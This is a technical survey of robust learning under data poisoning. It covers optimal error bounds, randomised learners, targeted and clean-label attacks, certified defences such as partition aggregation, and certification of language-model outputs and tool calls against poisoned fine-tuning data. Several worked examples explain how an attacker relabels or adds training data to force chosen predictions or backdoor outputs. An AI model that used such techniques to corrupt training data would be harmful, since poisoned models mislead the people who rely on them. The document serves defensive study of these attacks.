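Choosing the rule more cleverly cannot reduce the worst-case error below 2ε. Suppose a single newsletter makes up 20% of a company's mail, and the rest is easy to classify. The newsletter could be spam or legitimate, and the class contains rules for both cases. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can relabel half of the newsletter's copies in the training data. The learner then receives the same data whichever label is correct, with half the copies marked spam and half marked legitimate.

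A deterministic classifier gives every copy of the newsletter the same label. Whichever label it gives, it misclassifies 20% of the mail if the other label is correct. As in the lower bound for averages, more data does not help. A classifier that flips a fair coin for each copy has an error of 10% whether the newsletter is spam or legitimate. Any other probability raises the error above 10% in one of the two cases.

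*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) credits this argument to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, both the 2ε limit under nasty noise and Kearns and Li's ε/(1 − ε) limit under malicious noise hold for deterministic answers in any class that meets mild conditions.

The coin flip hedges against the worse case. Always answering "spam" gives an error of either 0 or 20%, which also averages 10% if both cases are equally likely. Randomising therefore helps only if the designer cares about the worse case, which is reasonable against an attacker who knows the classifier. Blanc also argues that a probability is more informative than a bare label, as in a weather forecast. A mail system could use a probability of one half as a reason to ask a person.

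The argument also depends on one input being very common. If every input is rare, a designer can flip the coin once for each possible input and keep the result, which gives a deterministic classifier with nearly the same error. If every input has a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, the resulting change in error has a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. Deterministic classifiers are therefore at a disadvantage mainly on data with frequent repeats, such as form letters or short search queries.

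Some papers on label corruption measure disagreement with the corrupted labels instead of with the true rule. By that measure, empirical risk minimisation already achieves an error of about ε, and randomising does not improve it. In the newsletter example, every possible answer disagrees with 10% of the corrupted labels, so the coin flip scores the same as a fixed answer that may be wrong on 20% of the mail. An analyst comparing published error rates needs to check which measure each paper uses.

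### The optimal errors

The table gives the smallest worst-case error that a learner can guarantee, apart from α. Empirical risk minimisation achieves all the deterministic values. Blanc proved that learners can reach all the randomised values with a number of examples proportional to V.

| Attack | Best deterministic | At ε = 0.1 | Best randomised | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) | 0.111 | ½ · ε/(1 − ε) | 0.056 |
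| Strong contamination, clean distribution unknown | 2ε | 0.20 | 1.5ε | 0.15 |
| Strong contamination, clean unlabelled data available | 2ε | 0.20 | ε | 0.10 |
| Label-only corruption | 2ε | 0.20 | ε | 0.10 |

A small change to the newsletter argument gives the malicious-noise row. The 900 clean emails now include 100 copies of the newsletter, and the attacker adds 100 more with the opposite label. The newsletter makes up 11.1% of clean mail, so a classifier that always gives it the same label can have an error of 0.111, while one that flips a coin has an expected error of 0.056.

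The value of 0.15 is less obvious, and neither of the earlier bounds, ε and 2ε, was tight. Blanc proves it with a construction that hides one mistake among many ordinary inputs. Suppose the learner receives 10,000 emails and can identify them only by sender. Sender A wrote 990 of them, sender B wrote 1,000, and 801 other senders wrote ten each. Each sender's mail is either all spam or all legitimate, and every combination of labels across senders is possible. The attacker overwrites all of B's emails, so that ten stay under B's name with the wrong label and the other 990 become emails from A, also with the wrong label.

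The learner now has 1,980 emails from A, half with each label, so it can only guess at random, which misclassifies about 5% of all mail. It also has 802 senders with ten consistently labelled emails each. One of them is B, who really sends 10% of the mail and whose label is wrong, but nothing distinguishes B from the others. The best policy is to trust all 802 labels, which misclassifies B's mail and brings the total error to about 15%.

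A clean sample of unlabelled mail would expose the attack, because B accounts for 10% of that mail but only 0.1% of the training data. The learner still can't tell whether B's ten remaining labels are correct, but it can now flip a coin for B as well. This reduces the total error to about 10%, the value in the third row. Clean unlabelled data can therefore lower the best possible error by a third. A deterministic classifier's worst-case error stays the same, because the newsletter attack doesn't change the inputs.

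### Doing well for every possible truth

The sender example is simple enough to suggest the right answer. For a general class, the learner needs a procedure, but it doesn't know which examples are false. Blanc avoids having to find them by requiring that, for every rule c in the class, the classifier do well enough if c is the true rule. How well it must do depends on how much corruption c would imply.

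Let W be the number of training examples whose labels disagree with c. Let R be the expected number of mistakes that the classifier makes on the examples whose labels agree with c. The loss for c is

(4R − 2W)/n,

and the classifier has to keep it at or below zero for every c in the class at once. In other words, R must be at most W/2.

If 100 of 1,000 examples are false, the true rule agrees with the 900 clean examples and disagrees with at most 100 labels, so W ≤ 100 and R ≤ 50. Under malicious noise, the classifier therefore makes at most 50 mistakes in expectation on the 900 clean examples, or 5.6%. Under strong contamination, it may also misclassify all 100 clean examples that the attacker removed, for a total of at most 150 in 1,000. The same learner is thus optimal for the first two rows of the table, without being given ε.

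If the best rule has an error of b on clean data, the same counting shows that the randomised classifier's error is at most 1.5(ε + b). When b = 0.03, the best rule disagrees with up to 130 labels, and the bound is 19.5%, compared with 23% for empirical risk minimisation. The randomised guarantee is better only when b is smaller than ε, so there is no proven gain on a noisy task with little corruption.

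#### The minimax step

We must still show that one classifier can satisfy all these conditions at once. Von Neumann's minimax theorem reduces this to an easier problem. Suppose that, whenever an opponent announces a probability distribution over the rules in the class, the learner can answer with a classifier whose average loss under that distribution is at most zero. Then some mixture of the learner's answers has loss at most zero for every rule.

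Answering a known lottery takes only a little algebra. At a given email, let p be the probability that a rule drawn from the lottery says "spam", and let q be the probability that the classifier says it. The average loss is at most zero for either training label if

(3p − 1)/(2p) ≤ q ≤ p/(2(1 − p)).

When 60% of the rules say "spam" (p = 0.6), q must be between 0.67 and 0.75. Following one rule drawn from the lottery gives 0.6, which is too low, while following the majority of the whole lottery gives 1, which is too high. Blanc instead draws seven rules and takes their majority vote with probability 16/19, and otherwise follows a single drawn rule. This gives 0.69 here and stays within the limits for every p. Majorities of fewer than seven rules do not change quickly enough near p = 1/2.

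The votes are necessary because the optimal classifier may not be a mixture of rules in the class. Suppose a company receives ten equally common email templates, and each rule in the class marks only one of them as spam. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can relabel the one spam template so that every training email is marked legitimate. The optimal classifier then never predicts spam and has an error of 10%, but every rule in the class predicts spam for some template. A random choice among the ten rules has a worst-case error of at least 18%. A majority vote of three different rules never predicts spam, because no template receives more than one vote.

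#### Finding the mixture

An exhaustive search over mixtures would be hopeless, but the following procedure finds a suitable one with an ordinary empirical risk minimiser:

1. Start with a mixture that contains any one rule from the class.
2. Build the classifier from the mixture by the voting scheme above.
3. Find the rule c with the largest loss. This is the rule with the smallest weighted number of training mistakes, where the weights run from 1, for examples the current classifier gets right with certainty, to 3, for those it gets wrong with certainty.
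4. If that loss is at most α, stop. Otherwise, in round t, give the new rule a weight of 2/(t + 2) in the mixture, scale down the others and return to step 2.

This is an instance of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to minimise a convex function. It needs on the order of 1/α rounds and V/α² examples. For linear classifiers with 100 input features and α = 0.05, that is 20 rounds and about 40,000 examples, ignoring constants. In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown that the lowest achievable error under malicious noise is half the deterministic error, but they reached it only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample proportional to V, they reached six sevenths of the deterministic error, or 0.095 at ε = 0.1.

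When only the labels are corrupted, the condition is simpler. The classifier must disagree with each rule c on no more training inputs, in expectation, than the labels do. Since the true rule disagrees with at most a fraction ε of the labels, the classifier's error is then at most about ε. Against a known lottery, the majority of the whole lottery satisfies this condition. In practice, the learner uses majorities of about 1/α² rules, which increases the requirement to about V/α⁴ examples and 1/α² calls to the minimiser. Blanc shows that this condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a fairness criterion that requires a predictor's errors to average out over every group in a given collection. Existing multiaccuracy software could therefore defend against false labels.

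### Using clean unlabelled data

To reach an error of ε under strong contamination, the learner has to take account of inputs that the attacker removed. Blanc does this by estimating, for each rule c, how many examples an attacker must have changed if c is the true rule. Disagreement between c and the labels is one sign of corruption. Another is a kind of input that is more common in the training data than in a clean unlabelled sample. For a detector f that flags some inputs, the estimate is

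(share of training examples that f flags or whose label disagrees with c) − (share of clean inputs that f flags).

Suppose newsletters make up 20% of clean mail but 30% of the training mail. A detector that flags newsletters then shows that the attacker changed at least 10% of the data, even if c agrees with every label. If c disagrees with the labels of non-newsletter emails that make up 5% of the training data, the estimate rises to 15%.

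The learner looks for a classifier such that, for every c, its error if c were the true rule is at most the largest such estimate for c. For the actual true rule, the estimate cannot exceed ε by more than sampling error, because it was about zero before the attack for every detector in a sufficiently simple family, and each replaced example adds at most one to the count. The classifier's error is therefore at most ε + α.

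A minimax argument proves that such a classifier exists, but Blanc gave no efficient way to find it and left this as an open problem. Five months later, Klivans and colleagues solved it with tools from online optimisation, the study of decisions made in rounds against changing objectives. Their algorithm also keeps a mixture of rules:

1. In each round, take a majority vote of the current mixture as that round's classifier, and derive a detector from how strongly the mixture leans towards one label at each input.
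2. Score every rule c by the classifier's error if c were true, minus the corruption estimate for c with that detector. A high score means that the classifier would have done too badly if c were true.
3. Use the empirical risk minimiser to find a rule that has scored highly so far, and add it to the mixture. This takes one call, on the training data and the clean inputs together, with weights and artificial labels computed from earlier rounds.
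4. At the end, classify each new input by picking a round at random and using its classifier.

One of Blanc's lemmas guarantees that the average score over the current mixture is never much above zero. The online method guarantees that no single rule has an average score far above that of the mixtures. The second guarantee applies to the true rule even though the algorithm never identifies it. Therefore, averaged over the rounds, the classifier's error exceeds the corruption estimate for the true rule by very little.

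The excess shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so the algorithm needs on the order of 1/α⁴ calls to the minimiser. The version in the proof uses (300/α)⁴ rounds, which is 1.3 × 10¹⁵ for α = 0.05. Such constants are usually far larger than necessary, but anyone using the method will have to find by experiment how many rounds are enough. The clean unlabelled sample needs about V/α⁴ inputs, up to a logarithmic factor, while the corrupted labelled sample needs only about V/α².

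### No single learner is optimal

Among deterministic classifiers, empirical risk minimisation is optimal for every attack in the table, so an analyst who uses it doesn't need to know which attack to expect. Randomised learners lose this advantage, as Blanc shows with a small example. Suppose 1,000 training emails include 150 copies of a newsletter, 100 labelled "spam" and 50 labelled "legitimate". The learner must choose the probability q of calling the newsletter spam.

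If the newsletter is legitimate and an attacker with ε = 0.1 relabelled 100 copies, the optimal guarantee for label-only corruption allows an error of 0.10. Since the newsletter is 15% of the mail, q can be at most 2/3. If the newsletter is instead spam and an attacker used malicious noise with ε = 0.05 to add the 50 copies marked "legitimate", it makes up 100 of the 950 clean emails. The optimal guarantee then allows an error of only 0.026, so q must be at least 3/4, and no value of q satisfies both limits.

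The learner built for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise. It guarantees an error of at most 1.5ε under strong contamination, and therefore also under label-only corruption, so it improves on empirical risk minimisation in every row of the table. If an analyst is certain that the attacker can corrupt only the labels, choosing the other learner reduces the guaranteed error from 0.15 to 0.10.

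### When minimising training mistakes is infeasible

All of these algorithms require finding the rule with the fewest training mistakes. For linear classifiers, or halfspaces, this is NP-hard, as is computing Tukey's median. Software instead minimises a convex loss, which is much easier but provides none of these guarantees, since one distant example can ruin an ordinary linear SVM.

Klivans and colleagues also give a direct algorithm that needs no such minimiser. It replaces the rules with polynomials that approximate them on clean inputs and improves the coefficients by gradient steps. A polynomial that behaves well on clean inputs can take enormous values at false ones, so the algorithm filters the data in every round. As with the spectral filter for means, each pass removes at least as many false examples as clean ones, apart from a small initial loss. (The team says that GPT-6 Astra,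 an OpenAI model, helped to complete this part of the proof, and that they have fully verified it.)

The algorithm reaches ε + α for halfspaces when the inputs are normally distributed, or when they are independent yes-or-no values with equal probabilities. Its running time is about d raised to a power of order 1/α², where d is the number of inputs. For d = 100 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could run. For decision trees of size s over yes-or-no inputs, the power is only of order log(s/α), so small trees are much easier to learn.

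The exponent for halfspaces may be unavoidable. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related task with yes-or-no inputs, where the learner's error on corrupted labels must be within α of the best halfspace's. The best known algorithm for this task has the same exponent. An algorithm with a lower power of 1/α would also speed up learning parities from noisy labels, which researchers believe is hard.

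The error has to be larger if the learner runs in polynomial time. Several such learners withstand strong contamination when the inputs follow a normal distribution or, more generally, a log-concave one (a family of smooth, single-peaked distributions). According to Klivans and colleagues, every earlier efficient learner had an error guarantee of 2ε or worse. If the inputs are normal and the attacker can change only the labels, a 2015 algorithm can bring disagreement with the corrupted labels to within any chosen factor above 1 of the lowest possible. Its error against the true rule can then be slightly more than 2ε, about what exact empirical risk minimisation would guarantee.

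Yes-or-no inputs are harder than normally distributed ones. Proofs for normally distributed inputs rely on few points lying close to any boundary, but with yes-or-no inputs, a large share of the points can lie exactly on the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found the first polynomial-time learner for this case. It identifies the few inputs that most influence the label and treats the combined effect of the others as roughly normal noise. It then estimates the large coefficients before the small ones. In parallel, it tries a rule that uses only the influential inputs, then checks which attempt succeeded.

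The guaranteed error is of order ε^(1/25) + α. Ignoring constants, the first term is 0.91 at ε = 0.1, which is worse than flipping a coin, and it falls below one half only when ε is below about 3 in 100 million. The team says the exponent could probably be improved, and the algorithm may do much better on real data than the proof guarantees. For now, the result shows that a polynomial-time algorithm is possible, but a designer can't use the bound to choose between learners.

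### Extra examples with correct labels

In all of these attacks, the damage comes from false labels or missing data. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker who can neither falsify labels nor remove data. The attacker sees n clean examples and adds others of its choice, all with correct labels. A company could produce the same kind of data without any attacker by looking at its first sample and then collecting more examples of the cases it finds interesting.

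When the attacker adds no examples, the best learners have an expected error of order V/n. One of them, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, takes the training inputs together with the new input and chooses its predictions so that few would be wrong if each input in turn were the unlabelled one. This guarantees a low expected error only if the new input is equally likely to be any of them. The attacker breaks this symmetry by choosing additions that depend on the clean sample. Larsen and colleagues construct a problem with V = 1 in which n correctly labelled additions raise the algorithm's expected error to 1/4, however large n is.

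Other optimal learners train on many subsets of the data and take a majority vote. Their proofs use the fact that rules trained on separate clean subsets are unlikely to fail together, and the added examples can link those failures. If every subset has at least t examples, 2n/t additions are enough to raise the error on some problems to the order of

(V/n) · log(n/V).

The known optimal voting methods use subsets that contain a constant share of the data, so a constant number of additions does this, even when n is in the millions. The harm is limited, however, and the error still goes to zero as n grows. With V = 10 and n = 10,000, it rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%, ignoring constants.

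Empirical risk minimisation keeps its error guarantee, of the order of (V/n) · log(n/V), however many examples the attacker adds. The proof uses uniform convergence: with enough clean data, the training error of every rule in the class is simultaneously close to its true error. Any rule with a substantial true error therefore makes a mistake on at least one clean example. Since the added labels are correct, the true rule makes no mistakes on the whole training set, so the minimiser never chooses a bad rule. The randomised learners described earlier also take votes, but their proofs use uniform convergence too, so this attack doesn't undermine them.

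The one-inclusion graph algorithm recovers its optimal error if the attacker has to choose the additions without seeing the clean sample. Subsampling generally removes the advantage of seeing the data, but it doesn't help here because discarding so much data increases the error by far more than the logarithmic factor it would remove. Nobody knows whether some other learner can achieve V/n against an attacker who sees the sample. A simple majority vote of all the rules in the class makes no mistakes on any of the problems that Larsen and colleagues constructed, so their examples show weaknesses of particular learners without establishing a limit for all learners.

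## Certifying individual predictions

A classifier that is almost always right can still be wrong about the one email an attacker targets. Suppose 1,000 senders each wrote ten of a company's 10,000 training emails, and each sender's mail is either all spam or all legitimate. The attacker can change ten labels, so ε = 0.1%. These changes can cause mistakes on at most 0.2% of the mail, the 2ε limit from the last section. But to get one particular email misclassified, the attacker only has to relabel the ten training emails from its sender, which works against any learner that treats the labels as correct. The same attack works for every sender, so every email is vulnerable, even though no single attack affects more than 0.2% of them.

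### How much targeted corruption can achieve

In the theory of targeted corruption, the attacker sees both the training set and the target input, then replaces up to a fraction ε of the examples. The learner does not know the target. Its error is now the probability that a random input is one the attacker can make it misclassify. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that if some rule in the class is perfect on clean data, the smallest error a learner can guarantee is of the order

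Vε,

where V is the VC dimension of the class. The limit on average error does not depend on V. In the email example, the class allows every combination of labels for the 1,000 senders, so V is 1,000 and Vε is 1.

The lower bound comes from inputs that are individually rare. If V − 1 inputs each have probability ε/2, a typical one makes up less than a fraction ε of the training set, so the attacker can relabel every copy of it. The learner then has no trustworthy information about that input's label. Together these inputs have probability of about Vε/2, so the error is on the order of Vε.

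A voting learner achieves the same order. It splits the training set into about 7εn parts, trains a model on each and returns the majority answer. With a million examples and ε = 0.01%, this gives 700 models, each trained on about 1,430 examples, and the attacker can affect at most 100 of them. If fewer than a sixth of the clean models are wrong about an input, then fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, and the majority is still right. The share of inputs on which a sixth or more of the clean models are wrong is at most six times the average model's error. The one-inclusion graph algorithm has an error of at most about V/m when trained on m examples. For V = 10 and m = 1,430, that is about 0.7%, so the attacker can succeed on at most about 4.2% of inputs.

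More data would add parts without making them larger, so the bound would stay at 4.2%. For linear classifiers with 100 features, the bound is 42%. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and the true figures may be much lower.

If no rule is perfect, deterministic learners do badly under attack. Suppose a company receives the same email over and over, and a fair coin decides whether each copy counts as spam. No learner can have an error below 50%, but one that predicts the more common label among 10,000 training copies is wrong nearly every time under attack. The more common label rarely has more than 5,150 copies, so an attacker who knows the target's label can nearly always make the opposite label more common by changing at most 1.5% of the training labels.

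A randomised learner avoids this by letting its probability of predicting "spam" rise gradually with the share of spam labels. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) use a learner that picks a rule at random, where each rule's probability falls exponentially with the number of mistakes it makes on the training data. They prove that the learner's error exceeds the best rule's by at most the order of √(Vε), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can guarantee less. For V = 10 and ε = 0.01%, √(Vε) is 3.2%, compared with 0.1% for Vε, both before constants. The random choices need not be secret, because they also show how to convert any randomised learner into one with the same guarantee against an attacker who sees its random bits.

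#### Attackers who add only correct labels

Correctly labelled examples added to the training data barely affect the average error of empirical risk minimisation, but they can still control individual predictions. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and each rule marks one interval as positive. Suppose that every input is negative, and that the learner marks as positive the longest interval containing no training example. With 1,000 examples spread at random, that interval covers about 0.75% of the range, so the learner's error is about 0.75%.

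To make this learner call 0.4321 positive, an attacker adds negative examples inside all the wider gaps until the gap around 0.4321 is the widest. This takes about 160 additions for a typical target. Because the widest gap is now narrower, the average error falls to about 0.2%, and a test of average accuracy would show an improvement. A learner that picks the shortest interval containing all positive examples is immune, because adding correctly labeled examples never increases the set of inputs it gets wrong. Both learners make no mistakes on the training data and differ only in which of the equally good rules they choose.

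Linear classifiers are much more vulnerable. With two or more features, no learner can keep the share of attackable inputs low for every clean distribution if inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary and the attacker can add any number of examples. If all inputs are at least some minimum distance from the boundary, a learner can do this, but the number of training examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. The SVM needs exponentially many even if the attacker adds only one example.

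Blum and colleagues show that if the attacker can add at most t examples, on the order of Vt/α training examples are enough to keep the attackable share below α, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes require this many. With n examples, α is then about Vt/n, which is the same Vε as for false labels because t/n is the corruption fraction. Verifying every label therefore does not guarantee that individual predictions are protected.

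### Certified radius and certified accuracy

These results limit how many inputs an attacker could choose from but don't identify them, whereas a certificate applies to one specific input. The true radius of a prediction is the largest number of training examples that an attacker can change, in any way the threat model allows, without changing the prediction. Checking every possible change is usually infeasible, so a certificate proves a lower bound on the true radius, called the certified radius. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calls a certificate exact if this bound equals the true radius.

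Certificates are useful even after an attack. If the certified radius is 8 and the attacker changed at most 8 training examples, the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean data.

A certified prediction may still be wrong. A filter that calls every email legitimate has an unlimited certified radius, even on the spam it misclassifies. Researchers therefore compare learners by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a learner classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least k. It equals the clean accuracy at k = 0 and falls as k increases.

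Suppose one filter has certified accuracies of 90%, 60% and 20% at k = 0, 5 and 20, and another has 80%, 70% and 10%. The second is better if an analyst expects five changes, and the first is better if they expect none or twenty. Neither the median radius nor the area under the curve would show this. The curves must also count the same kind of change, since ten label flips are not equivalent to ten arbitrary replacements. Certified accuracy is computed as if the attacker could choose a different attack for each input, so accuracy under any single attack of size k is at least as high as the certified accuracy at k.

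### Partition aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies a prediction by a vote among models, for example 50, each trained on a separate part of the training data. The method works with any kind of model.

1. Apply a hash function, which turns the contents of each example into a number from 1 to 50, and put the example in the part with that number.
2. Train one model on each part, with all random choices fixed in advance.
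3. Let the 50 models vote on each new input, and settle ties by a fixed rule.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example changes one part and at most one vote. If the vote is 34 to 16, each changed vote can reduce the lead of 18 by two. Nine insertions or deletions can therefore tie the vote at 25 to 25, so the certified radius is nine if ties go to the original winner and eight otherwise.

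A replacement counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two different parts, so the same 34 to 16 vote survives only four replacements. Hanneke and colleagues divide the data by position, so a replacement affects only one part, but an insertion could shift examples across many parts. If the attacker can change only labels, the system can assign examples to parts using only their inputs, so each label flip affects one part and the vote survives nine flips.

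Levine and Feizi used this method on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, they certified at least half against nine insertions. Nine images are 0.018% of the training set, so an analyst who expects ε = 1% would have no guarantee for a typical photograph.

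#### What more parts cost

No vote among 50 models can survive more than 25 changes, and surviving 500 takes at least 1,000 models. But splitting the data into more parts leaves fewer examples for each model. The table shows this tradeoff for a task with two labels, 50,000 examples and V = 10, using the error bound V/m for a model trained on m examples. The vote is wrong only on inputs that at least half of the models get wrong, so its error is at most twice their average error. The last column gives half the correct label's average lead when every model's error equals the bound, which is roughly the certified radius.

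| Parts | Examples per part | Error of one model, at most | Clean accuracy of the vote, at least | Half the average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 1% | 98% | 24.5 |
| 250 | 200 | 5% | 90% | 112.5 |
| 1,250 | 40 | 25% | 50% | 312.5 |
| 2,500 | 20 | 50% | No guarantee | 0 |

Moving from 50 to 250 parts multiplies the radius by almost five and lowers the guaranteed clean accuracy by eight points. Beyond 1,250 parts, both the radius and the guaranteed accuracy get worse. Real models often do better than the bound, so the best way to choose the number of parts is to plot certified accuracy for several values.

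Other methods may not improve on this tradeoff by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if an accurate prediction takes at least m clean examples, no learner with n examples can withstand more than a constant multiple of n/m corrupted ones. With m = 100 and n = 50,000, n/m is 500. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

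### Overlapping parts, bagging and noise

The method in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the parts overlap. For example, it could divide the data into 100 small pieces and train 100 models on two pieces each. A changed example then affects two votes in 100, the same share as one vote in 50. The method improves on separate parts when the two models trained on a piece disagree, because an attacker who corrupts that piece gains nothing from a model that already votes for the rival class. It requires training twice as many models.

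Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data. Suppose each sample consists of 1,000 random draws from 50,000 examples, and the vote again splits 68% to 32%. If an attacker replaces m examples, a sample contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − m/50,000)^1,000.

In the worst case, every model with such a sample switches to the rival. The prediction holds as long as the probability of such a sample is below 18%, half of the lead. That probability is 16.5% for nine replacements and 18.1% for ten, so the prediction holds for up to nine replacements, compared with four under hashing.

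However, the 68% refers to all possible samples, and a finite number of models gives only an estimate of it. With 1,000 models and 99.9% confidence, allowing for this uncertainty reduces the certified radius to about seven. So bagging needs 20 times as many models as the 50-part vote, and its certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also mentions hash bagging, which aims to improve the guarantee for many inputs at once.

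#### Certificates based on f-divergences

Bagging certificates assume that one bad example in a sample can control the model, which is too pessimistic if the attacker can change each example only slightly. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, add random noise to every sampled example, which partly hides small changes. Their threat model limits how many examples the attacker can corrupt, how much each input can change, and how much the test input can change. It also specifies whether labels can change. The attacker can't insert or delete examples.

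An f-divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and total variation distance is one example. Here the two distributions are those of the noisy training samples with and without the attack. If their total variation distance is at most τ, no label's share of the vote can change by more than τ. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and changes of size at most r, Rose and Oprea's bound is the average of

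2Φ(r√s/(2σ)) − 1

over the random number s of corrupted examples in a sample. If r = σ in the bagging example, 27 replacements keep this below 18%, three times as many as without noise. This assumes that the vote still splits 68% to 32%, but noise makes the models less accurate and usually narrows the lead.

In the experiments, the benefit disappeared quickly as the attacker's changes grew. On MNIST, limiting each change to a distance of 1 increased the certified radius substantially, but with a limit of 2, the certificate was nearly the same as for plain bagging, which allows changes of any size. Adding noise to labels helped only on tasks with two classes. The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

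The framework does best against backdoors. In distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, it kept a certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training data corrupted. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling gave no useful guarantees beyond 0.5%. A partition vote can also handle triggers, but a certificate for a clean image does not cover the same image with a trigger. The analyst has to compute a certificate for the altered image, and it guarantees only that the prediction matches the one clean training would have given.

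### Generated text and tool calls

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have an ensemble vote on each token and append the winner before voting on the next. The certified radius of a passage is the smallest certified radius among its tokens.

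Stability means that the attacker cannot change the output at all, while validity means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token, with 8 votes for "You", 7 for "I" and 5 for "To". Changing one vote from "You" to "I" makes "I" the winner, so the output is not stable. An attacker who wants "Sure", which has no votes, must change six votes to make it the outright winner. Validity is often more relevant, because many differences in wording are harmless.

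The largest test concerned an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small language model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, on each. The median certified radius against a switch to another valid tool call was 249 insertions or deletions, or 0.5% of the data. Replacing an example takes one deletion and one insertion, so this corresponds to 124 replacements.

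The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median radius was close to the maximum of 250, so the models were nearly unanimous in at least half of the cases. But this median includes wrong choices, and certified accuracy can't exceed 67% at any budget. Each response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but lowered the median radius to 163 and the accuracy to 54%. Such certificates also don't cover the data used to train the original model.

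Longer outputs are harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker also divided a set of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 parts and trained three models on each by direct preference optimisation. With 20 votes, a result is certain to survive nine changed votes only if all 20 agree. Some of the tests used a run-off, in which all models chose between the two tokens that led the first vote.

| Model | First token stable against 9 changes, plain vote | First token stable against 9 changes, run-off | Average stable length against 1 change, run-off |
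|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 62.0% | 8.1 tokens |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 42.4% | 8.3 tokens |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 53.9% | 8.0 tokens |

A collective certificate gives much higher figures by considering 100 prompts together, since the attacker has to use the same corrupted data for all of them. For Gemma2-2B and nine changes, it raised the share of prompts certified from 26.2% to 95.5%, where a certified prompt is one for which the attacker could not turn the first token into the harmful one. However, it does not identify which prompts remain safe. An attacker who cares about only one prompt can use all the allowed changes on it, so the lower figure is the relevant one for targeted corruption.

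### Predictions that are safer than their certificates

An input without a useful certificate may still be hard to attack. Ghitu and Wicker corrupted a tenth of the preference data, far more than any 20-part vote can certify, using an existing attack that makes a model mention a chosen subject. Where the attack worked best on a single model, the vote reduced its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. This is little evidence about attacks designed against the ensemble, but it suggests that the certificate rests on a far too pessimistic assumption, that one corrupted example can change any model's vote.

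Mohgaonkar and colleagues replace that assumption with a calculation for attacks on labels. They compute how many label flips it would take to change each model's vote to each other label, then find the combination with the fewest flips that changes the result. Suppose ten models split 8 to 2. The usual certificate covers three label flips, since a fourth changed vote would reverse the result. If changing any of the eight votes takes at least 30 flips, the attacker needs at least 120, and the certified radius is 119. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation gave a median radius up to 26.5% higher than 1,000 parts without it, so much of the need for many small parts came from the crude certificate. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods, and the team has to use looser bounds for real networks.

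In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid this simplification by writing the attacker's choices, every step of gradient descent and the final predictions as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable represents whether the attacker changes each example. Solving the problem gives the worst possible attack and a proof that no attack is worse. If the solver runs out of time, its current bound is still a valid certificate. In the paper's tests, older methods that bound each training step separately could not guarantee a test accuracy above 0%.

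The computation required limits the method to tiny problems. Sosnin and colleagues tested linear models on 80 to 320 training examples, allowing an hour for each run. On an artificial data set of 100 points, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only for up to five label flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five points out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Each proof also covers only one random seed and one order of the training data, so training again with another seed requires a new proof.

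## Testing a learner with simulated attacks

Most learners have no useful certificate. Exact proofs cover at most a few hundred training examples, and the voting methods require replacing one model with many. For other learners, an analyst can corrupt the training data, train on the result and measure the error on clean test data. If an attack raises the error to 20%, the worst-case error is at least 20%, which can be enough to rule the learner out. A failed attack does not show that the learner is safe, because a better attack may succeed. Tukey's bisquare, for example, would pass a test that used only extreme values.

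### How to run the test

1. Write down what the attacker knows and can change. Count ε as a share of the data the learner receives. Some papers divide the added examples by the clean ones, so their "30%" is 0.3/1.3, or 23%, of the training set.
2. Design a separate attack for each learner, including any cleaning step it uses. False examples designed to harm one learner may do little to another, which would then look better than it is.
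3. Train at several values of ε, starting at zero, and measure the error on clean examples kept out of training.
4. Repeat with new random seeds and new samples of the data.
5. For each learner, plot the average error under the most damaging attack against ε, and report the error at ε = 0 beside it.

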